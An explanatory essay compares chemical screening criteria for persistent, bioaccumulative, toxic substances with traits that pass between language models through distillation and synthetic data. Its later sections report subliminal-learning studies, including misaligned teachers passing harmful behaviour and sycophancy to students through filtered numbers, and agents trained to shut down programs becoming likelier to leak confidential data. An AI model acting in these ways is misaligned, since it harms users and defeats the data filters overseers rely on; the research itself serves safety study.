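# Screening AI traits that persist and amplify across model generations, on the model of persistent-pollutant regulation

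## Models trained on the outputs of other models, and the comparison with pollutants

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, which lets it answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train a model on batches of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions fit the examples a little better. People wrote nearly all the examples for the early models, but other language models now write a large share of them. A model trained on this text can acquire habits of the model that wrote it, such as a tendency to flatter or a favorite word.

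Chemical regulators use numerical criteria to identify substances that last for a very long time in the environment, build up in animals and people, and do harm. They call these substances persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). Similar criteria might also identify the habits of language models that are likely to last, grow and do harm.

### How a language model is made

Most developers disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its model Olmo 3 along with the final model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage. The model is a year old and small (the larger version has 32 billion parameters), but it shows where model-written text enters the training process.

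Pre-training comes first and uses over 90% of the computing power. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. For Olmo 3, this text contained about 5.9 trillion tokens. Three quarters came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest came from scientific papers, computer code and mathematical web pages. The developers added no synthetic data (training data written by a model) at this stage, but some got in anyway because the web now contains so much of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025,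 compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

That figure overstates what a new model takes in. It counts pages rather than words, it includes pages that a model merely edited, and developers filter the web heavily before they train on it. Olmo 3's web data also stops at the end of 2024, when the share was nearer a tenth, going by those growth rates. But filtering can also raise the share of model-written text. Olmo 3's developers ranked web pages with a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it may well favour pages that read like a chatbot. Some developers also add synthetic data to pre-training on purpose. The 8.2 trillion tokens used to train A.X K2, a model from the Korean company SKT, include text from "stronger open-source models", according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

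Olmo 3 then went through what its developers call midtraining, a shorter run on 100 billion tokens meant to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Models wrote a little over half of this text. The developers label 57.5 billion tokens synthetic, but that includes 5 billion tokens of Flan, an older collection that people put together mostly from templates. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote mathematical web pages. A further stage taught Olmo 3 to handle longer documents, using some exercises that OLMo 2, the previous version, wrote in the form of game shows, dinner parties and school quizzes.

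A model at this point continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, changes that. The dataset usually consists of prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the response. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, which writes out its steps before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million such pairs. Many of the prompts came from people, but most of the responses came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

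The developers then filtered those responses for signs of their origin, removing examples that mentioned other AI companies and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values too heavily. Before training the 32-billion-parameter version, they also removed answers in which the model called itself something other than Olmo. They evidently expected some characteristics of the source models to carry over, but this kind of filter catches only those visible in the text.

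Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, moving the model towards the answer marked as better and away from the other. The older method first trains a separate "reward model" to imitate people's ratings. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation, which skips this step and trains on the pairs themselves, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took the "better" answer from Qwen3 32B and the "worse" one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Nobody judged the pairs individually; the developers assumed that the larger model does better overall. Ettinger and colleagues report that further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but that those answers helped when paired with weak ones. The useful signal is the difference between the two answers, so it seems that this stage may strengthen any habit,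 wanted or not, in which the large Qwen model differs from the small one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can calculate the reward by comparing the result with the correct one or by running the code against tests. Answers in open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so Olmo 3's developers had another language model score each one between 0 and 1. The model still trains on its own text, but the other model influences it through these scores. If the judging model gives flattering answers higher scores, the model in training will flatter more.

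Olmo 3 is unusually open, but its recipe is much less unusual. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the published ancestry of 15 model families by hand. All except Mistral 7B depended somewhere on a closed commercial model, for instance to write or filter data or to grade answers. Some of the dependence is accidental. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic noticed an early version of Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, and found that it had unintentionally scraped Claude 3's outputs from the web.

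### Traits, teachers and lineages

A trait is a tendency in a model's behaviour that an observer can measure by counting how often it appears over many conversations. It is more general than a particular piece of content, such as the made-up facts in the Claude case.

Sycophancy is a familiar example. A user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. The user says it is surely Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. A researcher can measure this form of sycophancy, called sycophantic agreement, by counting how often the model drops a correct answer because the user objects.

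A model's preference can be hard to notice. The model might name the bear whenever someone asks for its favourite animal, yet give no hint of this in its answers about tax or cooking. Researchers deliberately produce such models to study subliminal learning, the passing of a trait through training data that has no visible connection with it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gave models such preferences by fine-tuning them on about 8,000 documents per animal. Qwen3-32B wrote the documents as if it were common knowledge that, say, bears are the best-loved animals, under instructions never to state a preference directly.

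The third kind is a stylistic quirk in wording, such as overusing "delve" or unnecessarily mentioning goblins in metaphors, as some commercial models have done.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hong and colleagues reserve the word for training that explicitly aims at mimicry, but the wider sense is more useful for studying traits, because a habit can pass from teacher to student even if nobody intended it to. If the student then writes training data for a third model, and the third for a fourth, the four models form a lineage, and each step is a generation. People also use "generation" to mean one released version of a commercial product.

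Outside the laboratory, model lineages branch and merge, unlike the simple chains an experimenter can set up, and developers lose track of them. The map of Olmo 3's ancestry contains 163 models, including Olmo 3's own versions. The Allen Institute avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But Llama 3.1 had rewritten prompts for the Big-Math dataset, which supplied prompts to a second dataset, which supplied prompts to Olmo 3.

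### Earlier comparisons with hazardous substances

Most people who compare AI with a hazardous substance mean it as a warning. In a talk reported in HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning with asbestos, saying that it turns up everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that its bad effects may appear when it is too hard to remove. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the career of Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies for nearly three decades. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* uses the comparison with plastics to argue for early, risk-based regulation and for teaching the public to recognise AI when they use it. These comparisons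 work without a close match between AI and the substance, as long as the reader sees a useful thing spreading before anyone has understood its harms.

In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), Leigh Dodds, a specialist in open data, started from REACH, the European Union's law on registering chemicals. A company that wants to make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance must register it and supply a standard set of safety information at its own cost. The principle is "no data, no market". Because some of the tests use animals, the law also pushes companies that register the same substance to share their results.

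Dodds considered how this would work for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, document their safety, and pool data and costs. After some years, others could perhaps reuse the trained models. He called it a thought experiment and listed objections: society may prefer to ban some uses outright, sharing might encourage companies to collect data that ought to stay restricted, and few uses of AI may have enough data in common to make pooling worthwhile. He borrowed registration and testing from REACH, but not its criteria for deciding which substances are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT).

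The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) borrows a numerical tool from pollution regulation, the tradable permit. Its permits ration the computing power that goes into advanced models but do not cover how those models behave once they exist.

The AI governance researcher Miranda Bogen made the fullest comparison in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). The paper begins with PFAS, the industrial compounds known as forever chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up, the chemicals were in raincoats, food packaging, drinking water and human blood. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in the same slow way. Her example is a hiring system that consistently ranks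 certain applicants lower. Over time it does damage comparable to rejecting them outright, but far fewer people notice.

Much of the essay is about measurement. By the 1970s American agencies were producing very different risk estimates from the same studies of asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from the high doses in experiments to the low doses people receive. In 1983 a National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, separated the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it, which the agencies had combined. Bogen wants the same separation for AI. She also warns that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. This applies to any numerical screen, because someone has to choose the cut-off that decides which cases count as a problem.

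Bogen points out two limits of the comparison. First, the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while the number of AI models keeps growing and a small edit can change how safe a model is. Second, generative models produce text and other content, so restricting them raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

The first limit looks like the harder one for a screen of traits. A chemical has a fixed structure, so regulators can apply a breakdown rate measured in one batch to another under similar conditions, but sycophancy measured in a model may be weaker or stronger after the next round of fine-tuning. Traits are easier to regulate than models in one respect, because models are replaced within months while the same few traits recur in new ones, so a list of traits would go out of date more slowly. The second limit matters most for preferences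 and opinions, because a rule about a model's political leanings comes much closer to regulating speech than a rule about how often it gives way to a mistaken user.

Neither Dodds nor Bogen proposes a level at which a trait should cause concern. Chemical law sets such levels for substances. If similar criteria can flag traits, they would have to specify how long a trait must survive later training to count as persistent, how much it must grow from one model to the next to count as accumulating, and how much harm it must cause for persistence and accumulation to matter. Four searches in December 2026, three of the web and one of research preprints, found no published proposal that sets such cut-offs, though a search this small could have missed one. The closest work found was by Hong and colleagues, who ask developers to disclose and evaluate what their models depend on but set no level at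 which an inherited trait would be too strong.

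## How chemicals are screened for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity

The best-known cut-offs for persistent chemicals are in the Stockholm Convention and the European Union's REACH law. The Stockholm Convention is a global treaty on persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which are carbon-based chemicals that last, build up in living things, travel far and do harm. Governments adopted it in 2001 with a list of twelve POPs, including the insecticide DDT, and criteria for adding more. REACH, whose registration system Leigh Dodds borrowed for AI, has similar criteria for chemicals that companies make in or import into the EU.

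### The Stockholm Convention's criteria

A government that wants to add a chemical to the Stockholm Convention must submit the evidence described in Annex D, *Information requirements and screening criteria*. The proposal starts by identifying the chemical by its names, registry number and molecular structure. A proposal may cover a family of related molecules, some of which break down much faster than others, so reviewers need to know exactly which ones the evidence describes.

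The next criterion is persistence, which the treaty measures by half-life, the time in which half of a chemical breaks down. A chemical meets this criterion if its half-life is longer than two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment (the mud at the bottom of rivers, lakes and seas). A government can instead offer other evidence that the chemical is persistent enough to deserve attention.

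The environmental chemist McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals currently under regulatory*, gives two reasons for the persistence criterion. The first is that a persistent chemical reaches higher concentrations than a short-lived one that enters the environment at the same rate. The second, more important reason is reversibility. Nobody knows all of a chemical's effects in advance, so people need to be able to end exposure when they discover a new one, but exposure to a persistent chemical continues long after a ban.

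The usual measure of bioaccumulation, or build-up in living things, is the bioconcentration factor. This is a chemical's concentration in an organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. Annex D sets the threshold at 5,000 for aquatic species. At that threshold, a fish in a lake with one microgram of the chemical per litre contains five milligrams per kilogram. Governments may instead use the bioaccumulation factor, which also counts chemical absorbed from food.

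If nobody has measured either factor, a simpler laboratory test can be used instead. Chemists shake the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. The concentration in the octanol must be more than 100,000 times that in the water (a log K<sub>ow</sub> above 5). A substance can also meet the criterion through strong accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or measurements from wild animals that give enough cause for concern. McLachlan traces the criterion to the 1990s, when scientists worried most about seals, whales and the people who eat them, and when most of the chemicals of concern in remote regions did accumulate in this way.

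Long-range transport is a criterion because the treaty is global. A government can cite worrying levels of the chemical far from any source, monitoring data that suggest it has travelled by air, water or migratory animals, or a model that predicts such travel. The monitoring data or model must also indicate that the chemical could pass into the environment where it arrives, since a gas that stays in the air may never reach fish. A chemical that travels mainly by air should have a half-life there of more than two days.

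The last criterion, adverse effects, has no numerical threshold. Either evidence of harm to health or the environment or toxicity data that indicate possible harm can satisfy it. McLachlan calls it the least specific of the criteria, with no guidance on how severe the effects should be or at what exposure to judge them. Under a separate paragraph, governments are to compare the toxic dose with the levels found or expected in distant places, but only "where possible". This comparison brings risk into Annex D, which is otherwise mostly about hazard, because it considers how much of the chemical people and animals encounter as well as its capacity to do harm.

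### The European Union's criteria

REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), has one category for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and another for substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). A substance can be classed as vPvB without being shown to be toxic. The table gives the REACH figures as they stood in July 2020.

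| | Stockholm Convention | REACH, PBT | REACH, vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh water | over 2 months | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in sea water | over 2 months | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in freshwater sediment | over 6 months | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 6 months | over 180 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 6 months | over 120 days | over 180 days |
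| Bioconcentration factor | over 5,000 | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Long-range transport | required | not required | not required |
| Harm | evidence, no set figure | set figure or hazard class | not required |

The vPvB figures are almost the same as the treaty's. The PBT figures are lower in most rows, so a substance can be a PBT in Europe without qualifying for a global ban.

A substance meets REACH's toxicity criterion if the highest concentration with no observed effect in long-term tests on aquatic organisms is below 0.01 milligrams per litre. Companies can use the EC10, the concentration that produces a 10% effect, instead. A substance also meets the criterion if EU law classes it as a cause of cancer, mutations in reproductive cells, reproductive harm or organ damage after repeated exposure.

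Experts use judgment when applying these figures. REACH requires them to weigh all the available evidence together, including computer models, field measurements, medical studies and data on similar chemicals. They must also consider what a substance turns into, because a chemical that breaks down quickly can leave behind a very persistent product.

### From a proposal to a listing

Under the Stockholm Convention, a committee of 31 experts from the UN's five regional groups first screens each proposed chemical against Annex D. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile, which assesses whether long-range transport is likely to lead to harm serious enough to warrant global action. A separate risk management evaluation, in line with the Red Book's division, then covers the possible controls and their social and economic effects. The committee makes a recommendation, and a conference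 of the treaty's member countries decides whether to eliminate the chemical, restrict it, or minimise its unintentional release.

UV-328, an additive that protects plastic from ultraviolet light, went through these stages in a little over two years after Switzerland proposed its elimination. The pandemic delayed the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's September 2020 meeting until January 2021, when members met online. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021), which reports on environmental talks, members found the review particularly challenging because newer chemicals like UV-328 have been studied little. They also had doubts about how it travels, since much of the evidence concerned plastic debris in the ocean and seabirds. The committee nevertheless decided at that meeting that UV-328 met the Annex D criteria.

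In January 2022 the committee concluded from the risk profile that UV-328 warranted global action, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). In September 2022 it recommended eliminating the chemical, with temporary exemptions for uses such as motor vehicles, industrial machines and medical devices, according to the compliance consultancy Freyr Solutions' *POPRC-18 concludes with recommendations to list Dechlorane Plus and UV-328* (2022). The member countries agreed in May 2023. Food Packaging Forum's *UV-328 listed as POP under the Stockholm Convention* notes that UV-328 was the first chemical on the list without a halogen (an element such as chlorine, bromine or fluorine).

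Other reviews take much longer. The committee began work on a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2006 and did not recommend listing them until 2016. In 2025 it postponed a decision on brominated dioxins, which are by-products of burning waste and various industrial processes. There are up to 4,200 possible chemicals in this group, and most have no data of their own. The drafters had filled the gaps by "read-across", assuming that a chemical behaves like a similar, tested one. Several committee members did not accept this, or thought there was too little evidence of harm in distant places. Norway and the EU had proposed two more flame retardants, which were due for screening in September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

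By late 2025 the member countries had listed all 22 chemicals the committee had recommended. They have followed its advice on exemptions less closely. At their 2025 conference they added an exemption for UV-328 that the committee had never examined, and they attached extra exemptions to three newly listed chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that campaigners from the International Pollutants Elimination Network complained that countries were adding exemptions "just in case".

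### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Measuring a half-life in real sediment or a bioconcentration factor in live fish is slow and expensive, and companies make too many chemicals to do it for all of them. REACH therefore lets them start with screening tests. Persistence is usually screened with a "ready biodegradation" test, in which microbes in a flask have about four weeks to break the substance down, and bioaccumulation with the octanol test. Computer programs can estimate both results from the molecule's structure. A short test on aquatic organisms gives a first indication of toxicity.

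A company can stop there if the results show no sign of persistence or bioaccumulation. If they do, it has to investigate further by simulating degradation in natural water, soil or sediment, measuring bioconcentration, and testing long-term toxicity. It can skip these tests if it handles the substance as though it were a PBT or vPvB, but only under certain tightly controlled conditions of use.

The silicone compound D4 (octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane) illustrates the two rounds. The European Union collected the results in a draft proposal to list D4 and two related compounds, D5 and D6, under the Stockholm Convention. In the ready biodegradation test, only 3.7% of the D4 broke down in 29 days. Its log K<sub>ow</sub> was 6.49, above the treaty's threshold of 5. The more demanding tests confirmed that D4 persists and bioaccumulates. It had a half-life of 242 to 365 days in one freshwater sediment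 and a bioconcentration factor of 12,400 in fathead minnows. D6 had no simulation test, so the EU inferred its persistence from D4 and D5.

This arrangement is safe only if the cheap tests are designed to flag too many substances rather than too few. A false alarm means the company has to do another study, but a substance that passes by mistake may not be examined again.

More testing doesn't always settle whether a chemical exceeds a cut-off. D4 can fall on either side depending on the sediment, the temperature and the species of fish. In a different sediment, its half-life was just 47 days at 24°C, which the EU calculated to be equivalent to 123 days at 12°C. The first figure is far below the REACH limit of 120 days for freshwater sediment and the second is just above it, though both are below the Stockholm Convention's six months. In fish, two studies in carp gave bioconcentration factors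 of 3,000 to 4,000, using the same method that gave 12,400 in minnows.

### Where separate cut-offs go wrong

McLachlan has a more basic objection to the case against D4, which holds even if the less favourable measurements are right. D4, a raw material for silicones and an ingredient in personal care products, appears to meet every Stockholm criterion. It persists in sediment, accumulates in fish, and harms fish and water fleas at concentrations above about 5 micrograms per litre. In winter, the air in Svalbard, in the Arctic, contains about as much D4 as the air in southern Sweden.

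D4 meets these criteria, but in different places. It travels in air, but it is so volatile that little of it settles on land or water. What reaches water breaks down within days, so hardly any gets to the sediment, where it would persist. It accumulates in fish but not in mammals, yet in remote regions it is mostly in the air rather than in the water where fish live. The harmful concentration is about a tenth of D4's maximum solubility in water, and McLachlan doubts that a remote lake could ever reach that concentration.

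He supports this with a computer model by Xu and Wania, who compared D4 with PCB 180, a well-established pollutant. They assumed that industry released a million kilograms of each into the air every year. After 30 simulated years, about 200,000 kilograms of PCB 180 had accumulated in the Arctic, compared with half a kilogram of D4. In the model, D4 also disappeared fairly quickly after a ban. Similarly, in other modelling, a chemical that spreads through the environment like D4 and has half-lives at the REACH persistence limits would be 95% gone within one to two and a half years. These results undermine the main reason for worrying about persistence.

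McLachlan discloses that silicone and chemical industry bodies funded some of his earlier research, though this paper had no outside funding. The EU disagreed about the chemistry, arguing that D4's rapid breakdown in water had been shown only in clean laboratory water, and that in nature D4 sticks to particles and sediment, which slows its breakdown. It also cited sediment cores from Lake Pepin in the United States, which suggested a half-life in sediment of up to two and a half years. This is good evidence that D4 lasts in sediment near where people release it, but much weaker evidence that it builds up in the Arctic, which is the concern of a global treaty.

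The EU proposal was open for comment by July 2023 (Personal Care Insights, *EU proposes restricting D4, D5, D6 as persistent organic pollutants*, 2023). The European Commission has since closed the proposal, according to the trade association BASA's *Proposal to nominal D4, D5 & D6 as persistent organic pollutants (POPs)*, which gives no reason. D4 remains on the EU's own list of substances of very high concern, so the dispute is mainly about whether D4 is a global problem.

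Cut-offs can also let harmful chemicals through. McLachlan's examples are PFOS and PFOA, two of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Both are extremely persistent and are found worldwide, but neither has a bioconcentration factor above 5,000 in fish. The committee had to rely on other evidence to classify them as bioaccumulative. PFOS concentrations rise from prey to predator among air-breathing animals. For PFOA the studies disagreed, and the committee relied on those that found accumulation.

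Both chemicals are now on the treaty's list, so the experts avoided the mistake they would have made by relying on the bioconcentration figure alone. But when people take in PFOA mainly through drinking water, it hardly matters how much of it collects in fish. McLachlan points out that an animal can excrete a chemical quickly and still come to harm if the exposure never stops. For such cases he would drop the bioaccumulation criterion. *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation*, from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), sets out an alternative for protecting drinking water that replaces bioaccumulation with mobility. A substance counts as mobile if it binds only weakly to the organic matter in soil, so that water can carry it along.

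McLachlan considers wrongly screening out a chemical worse than wrongly flagging one, because the risk profile can correct a wrong flag, but a chemical that is screened out never gets a risk profile. To address both errors, he proposes relying less on the separate criteria and more on the comparison of exposure with toxic levels that Annex D already mentions.

### Following a chemical from release to accumulation

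Breivik, McLachlan and Wania (2023), in *Added value of the emissions fractions approach when assessing a chemical's potential*, tried to put part of this into practice. Their method estimates the fraction of a chemical's total emissions that disperses towards remote regions, the fraction that reaches land or water there, and the fraction that accumulates there. Each fraction is a portion of the one before, so a chemical that readily disperses and reaches land or water can have a high accumulated fraction even if it lasts only moderately long after it arrives. With separate cut-offs, the same chemical would fall below the one for persistence and not be assessed further.

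The threshold for each measure was the lowest value calculated for 14 established pollutants. For the accumulated fraction, this was about 8 grams for every tonne released. When the model was run on 12,615 industrial chemicals, 2,980 exceeded that threshold.

The usual screening tool, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combines a chemical's overall persistence with a measure of how far it travels or how much of it settles in remote places. The tool missed 1,693 of the 2,980, or 57%. Only 304 of them exceeded the half-life cut-offs for both air and water. The opposite error was rare, with the OECD tool flagging only 60 chemicals that fell below the new threshold.

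Some of the misses occurred because the OECD tool treats air and water as separate routes, when a chemical can use both. But 1,204 of the 1,693 are substances that barely evaporate and travel attached to particles in the air. The model assumes that they don't break down while attached. If they do, many of them would not arrive in such quantities, and the OECD tool would have missed considerably fewer chemicals. The threshold is also low, since a chemical only has to match the known pollutant that accumulates least. Breivik and colleagues have improved the estimate of exposure, but the toxicity test is still needed because a chemical can accumulate without being harmful.

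### The argument from persistence alone

Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* for a simpler screen, under which a sufficiently persistent chemical would face regulation whether or not anyone has shown that it accumulates in animals or harms them. They give a half-life of six months as an indication of high persistence, but leave the exact cut-off for later.

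Their first premise is that continued release of a highly persistent chemical leads to rising contamination. If people release an amount E every day and nothing but breakdown removes it, the total in the environment levels off at E × half-life ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 times E times the half-life in days. A half-life a thousand times longer therefore means a thousand times as much of the chemical, and a much longer wait before the total stops growing. In their model of the world's air, surface ocean and soil, chemicals with a half-life of 2 days levelled off after 20 days. Chemicals with a half-life of 2,000 days took between 33 and 48 years and reached totals more than 500 times as high. (The factor is below a thousand because some of the chemical escapes to the upper atmosphere, the deep sea and deep soil.)

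If a chemical is released at a steady rate, contamination eventually levels off. But that can take a few decades, which is long enough for a company to build a business on the chemical, and some PFAS may have half-lives of centuries.

The second premise is that higher concentrations make harmful effects more likely, including effects nobody has thought to look for. The best example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured them over the Atlantic, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Molina and Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A toxicity test would not have revealed this, because CFCs damaged the atmosphere rather than any organism directly.

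Third, the contamination is very hard to reverse once the harm is discovered. Cousins and colleagues modelled a chemical whose releases rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. With a short half-life, concentrations fell as releases fell. With a half-life of 2,000 days, they kept rising for more than four years after releases peaked and stayed high long after releases stopped. Cleanup is possible at contaminated sites but not in an ocean. They cite an estimate that PCB contamination in the EU cost up to 75 billion euros between 1971 and 2018.

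This argument does not depend on bioaccumulation. If a chemical stays in the environment much longer than in an animal's body, the animal will keep taking it in, and its exposure will be hard to reverse whatever the bioconcentration factor. Cousins and colleagues suggest that a "very persistent" rating under REACH could be enough to require companies to estimate and reduce their emissions, a duty that now applies only to PBT and vPvB substances. Regulators would phase out non-essential uses first and allow uses essential to health or safety until an alternative exists.

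The obvious objection to regulating chemicals for persistence alone is that it would restrict many harmless and useful ones. Searches in December 2026 found no direct reply to the paper from a company or regulator, though they were far from exhaustive. But Cousins and colleagues quote an internal document from the chemical company 3M, which says that persistence can be a concern "especially when coupled with other properties", and that not all fluorochemicals accumulate or have biological effects. This is the more conventional position, and the law was consistent with it. As far as Cousins and colleagues knew in 2019, no jurisdiction regulated a chemical for high persistence alone.

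They answer that so many highly persistent chemicals have done serious damage that the next one probably will too. This is the weakest part of the case. CFCs, PCBs and PFAS are famous because they did damage, and the paper does not count the persistent chemicals that have caused none. They mention one possible example, trifluoroacetic acid, which has fairly low toxicity as far as anyone knows, but they would still flag it. The point about reversibility doesn't depend on the track record, because even if most persistent chemicals are harmless, a regulator who waits for proof can't quickly undo the mistake when one turns out to be harmful.

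## What a trait is and how it passes from one model to another

Only a test defines a trait: a set of questions, a setting in which to ask them, and a rule for what counts as showing the trait. Unlike a chemical, a trait has no molecular structure to identify it, so it is harder to tell whether two researchers have measured the same trait, or whether a student model has the same trait as its teacher.

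### One trait or several

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gave a small Qwen model a preference for wolves and then asked it for its favourite animal in many different wordings. The result depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. The model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, which called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.9% under a system prompt that called it Qwen. Someone who tested only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that the model did not have the trait.

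Whether a test detects a trait also depends on how the test is scored. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) tracked a Qwen model's growing preference for cats through one training run. For about a thousand steps the model almost never named the cat as its favourite animal, and then the rate rose sharply. But the probability it assigned to the word "cat" had risen smoothly from the start. The usual settings for generating text exclude very unlikely words, so the preference did not appear in the answers until "cat" was likely enough to pass the cut-off.

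Traits can also split and merge. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told each teacher that it preferred one of 30 colours, animals or cities. They then trained a student on unrelated text from that teacher and measured how the probabilities of all 30 answers changed. A teacher told that it preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the taught one. That figure alone is weak evidence, since one of the 29 other answers will often gain more by chance, but in all 30 combinations of model, data and training method, the gains clustered among related answers, such as colours of similar hue. Students also tended to shift towards the whole group early in training and become more specific later. An observer could therefore find one preference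 for greenish colours or several separate preferences, depending on when they measured.

One trait can produce a different one, much as a chemical can break down into another that needs its own assessment. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a model on records in which software agents shut down other programs that were in their way. The model became more likely to leak confidential information, a different kind of misconduct.

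Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and measure how strongly the model uses it. But this activity doesn't always match the model's behaviour. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a "panicked" direction that had no effect on a small model's behaviour at any strength tested. These directions also differ from model to model, so measuring them doesn't reliably supply the missing structure.

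A usable definition of a trait would have to specify the questions, the system prompt, the scoring rule and the comparison model. Reporting results for related traits would also help. The comparison model matters because, according to the LessWrong post, fine-tuning on almost any data can change a model's answer to a question like "What is your favorite tree?" The best comparison is a student trained on similar data from a teacher without the trait. Even with that comparison, the definition covers only traits that somebody has thought to test for.

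### Visible examples, imitation and subliminal learning

The simplest way a trait passes from teacher to student is through visible examples. If a teacher flatters users and a developer trains a student on its answers, the student learns to write flattering answers. Verbal tics can spread the same way. A developer who knows what to look for can filter out such examples, as Olmo 3's developers did with visible signs of the source models.

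A developer who wants the student to imitate the teacher as closely as possible can also train it on the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a passage, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student far more information than text alone. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a few hundred distinct passages produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

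The same experiments show how imitation can pass on a trait that is absent from the text. The researchers removed passages that mentioned bears or related words, but students still picked up the teacher's preference for bears. Bear-related words had appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the researchers left the names of ten animals out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model. Much of the signal was therefore about animals, but it was in the teacher's probabilities, which someone reading the passages would not see.

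Subliminal learning needs neither visible examples nor access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, discovered the effect. A later version of the work appeared in the journal *Nature* under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). The main experiment works as follows:

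1. The researchers take a language model and give it a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. A typical request gives three numbers and asks for up to ten more, each with no more than three digits.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt about owls. This is the student.
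5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

With a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite did so 12% of the time, which shows that training on lists of numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

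Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, though it did not occur every time. The LessWrong post on confusion matrices notes that, in their experiments, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still learned to give harmful answers. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

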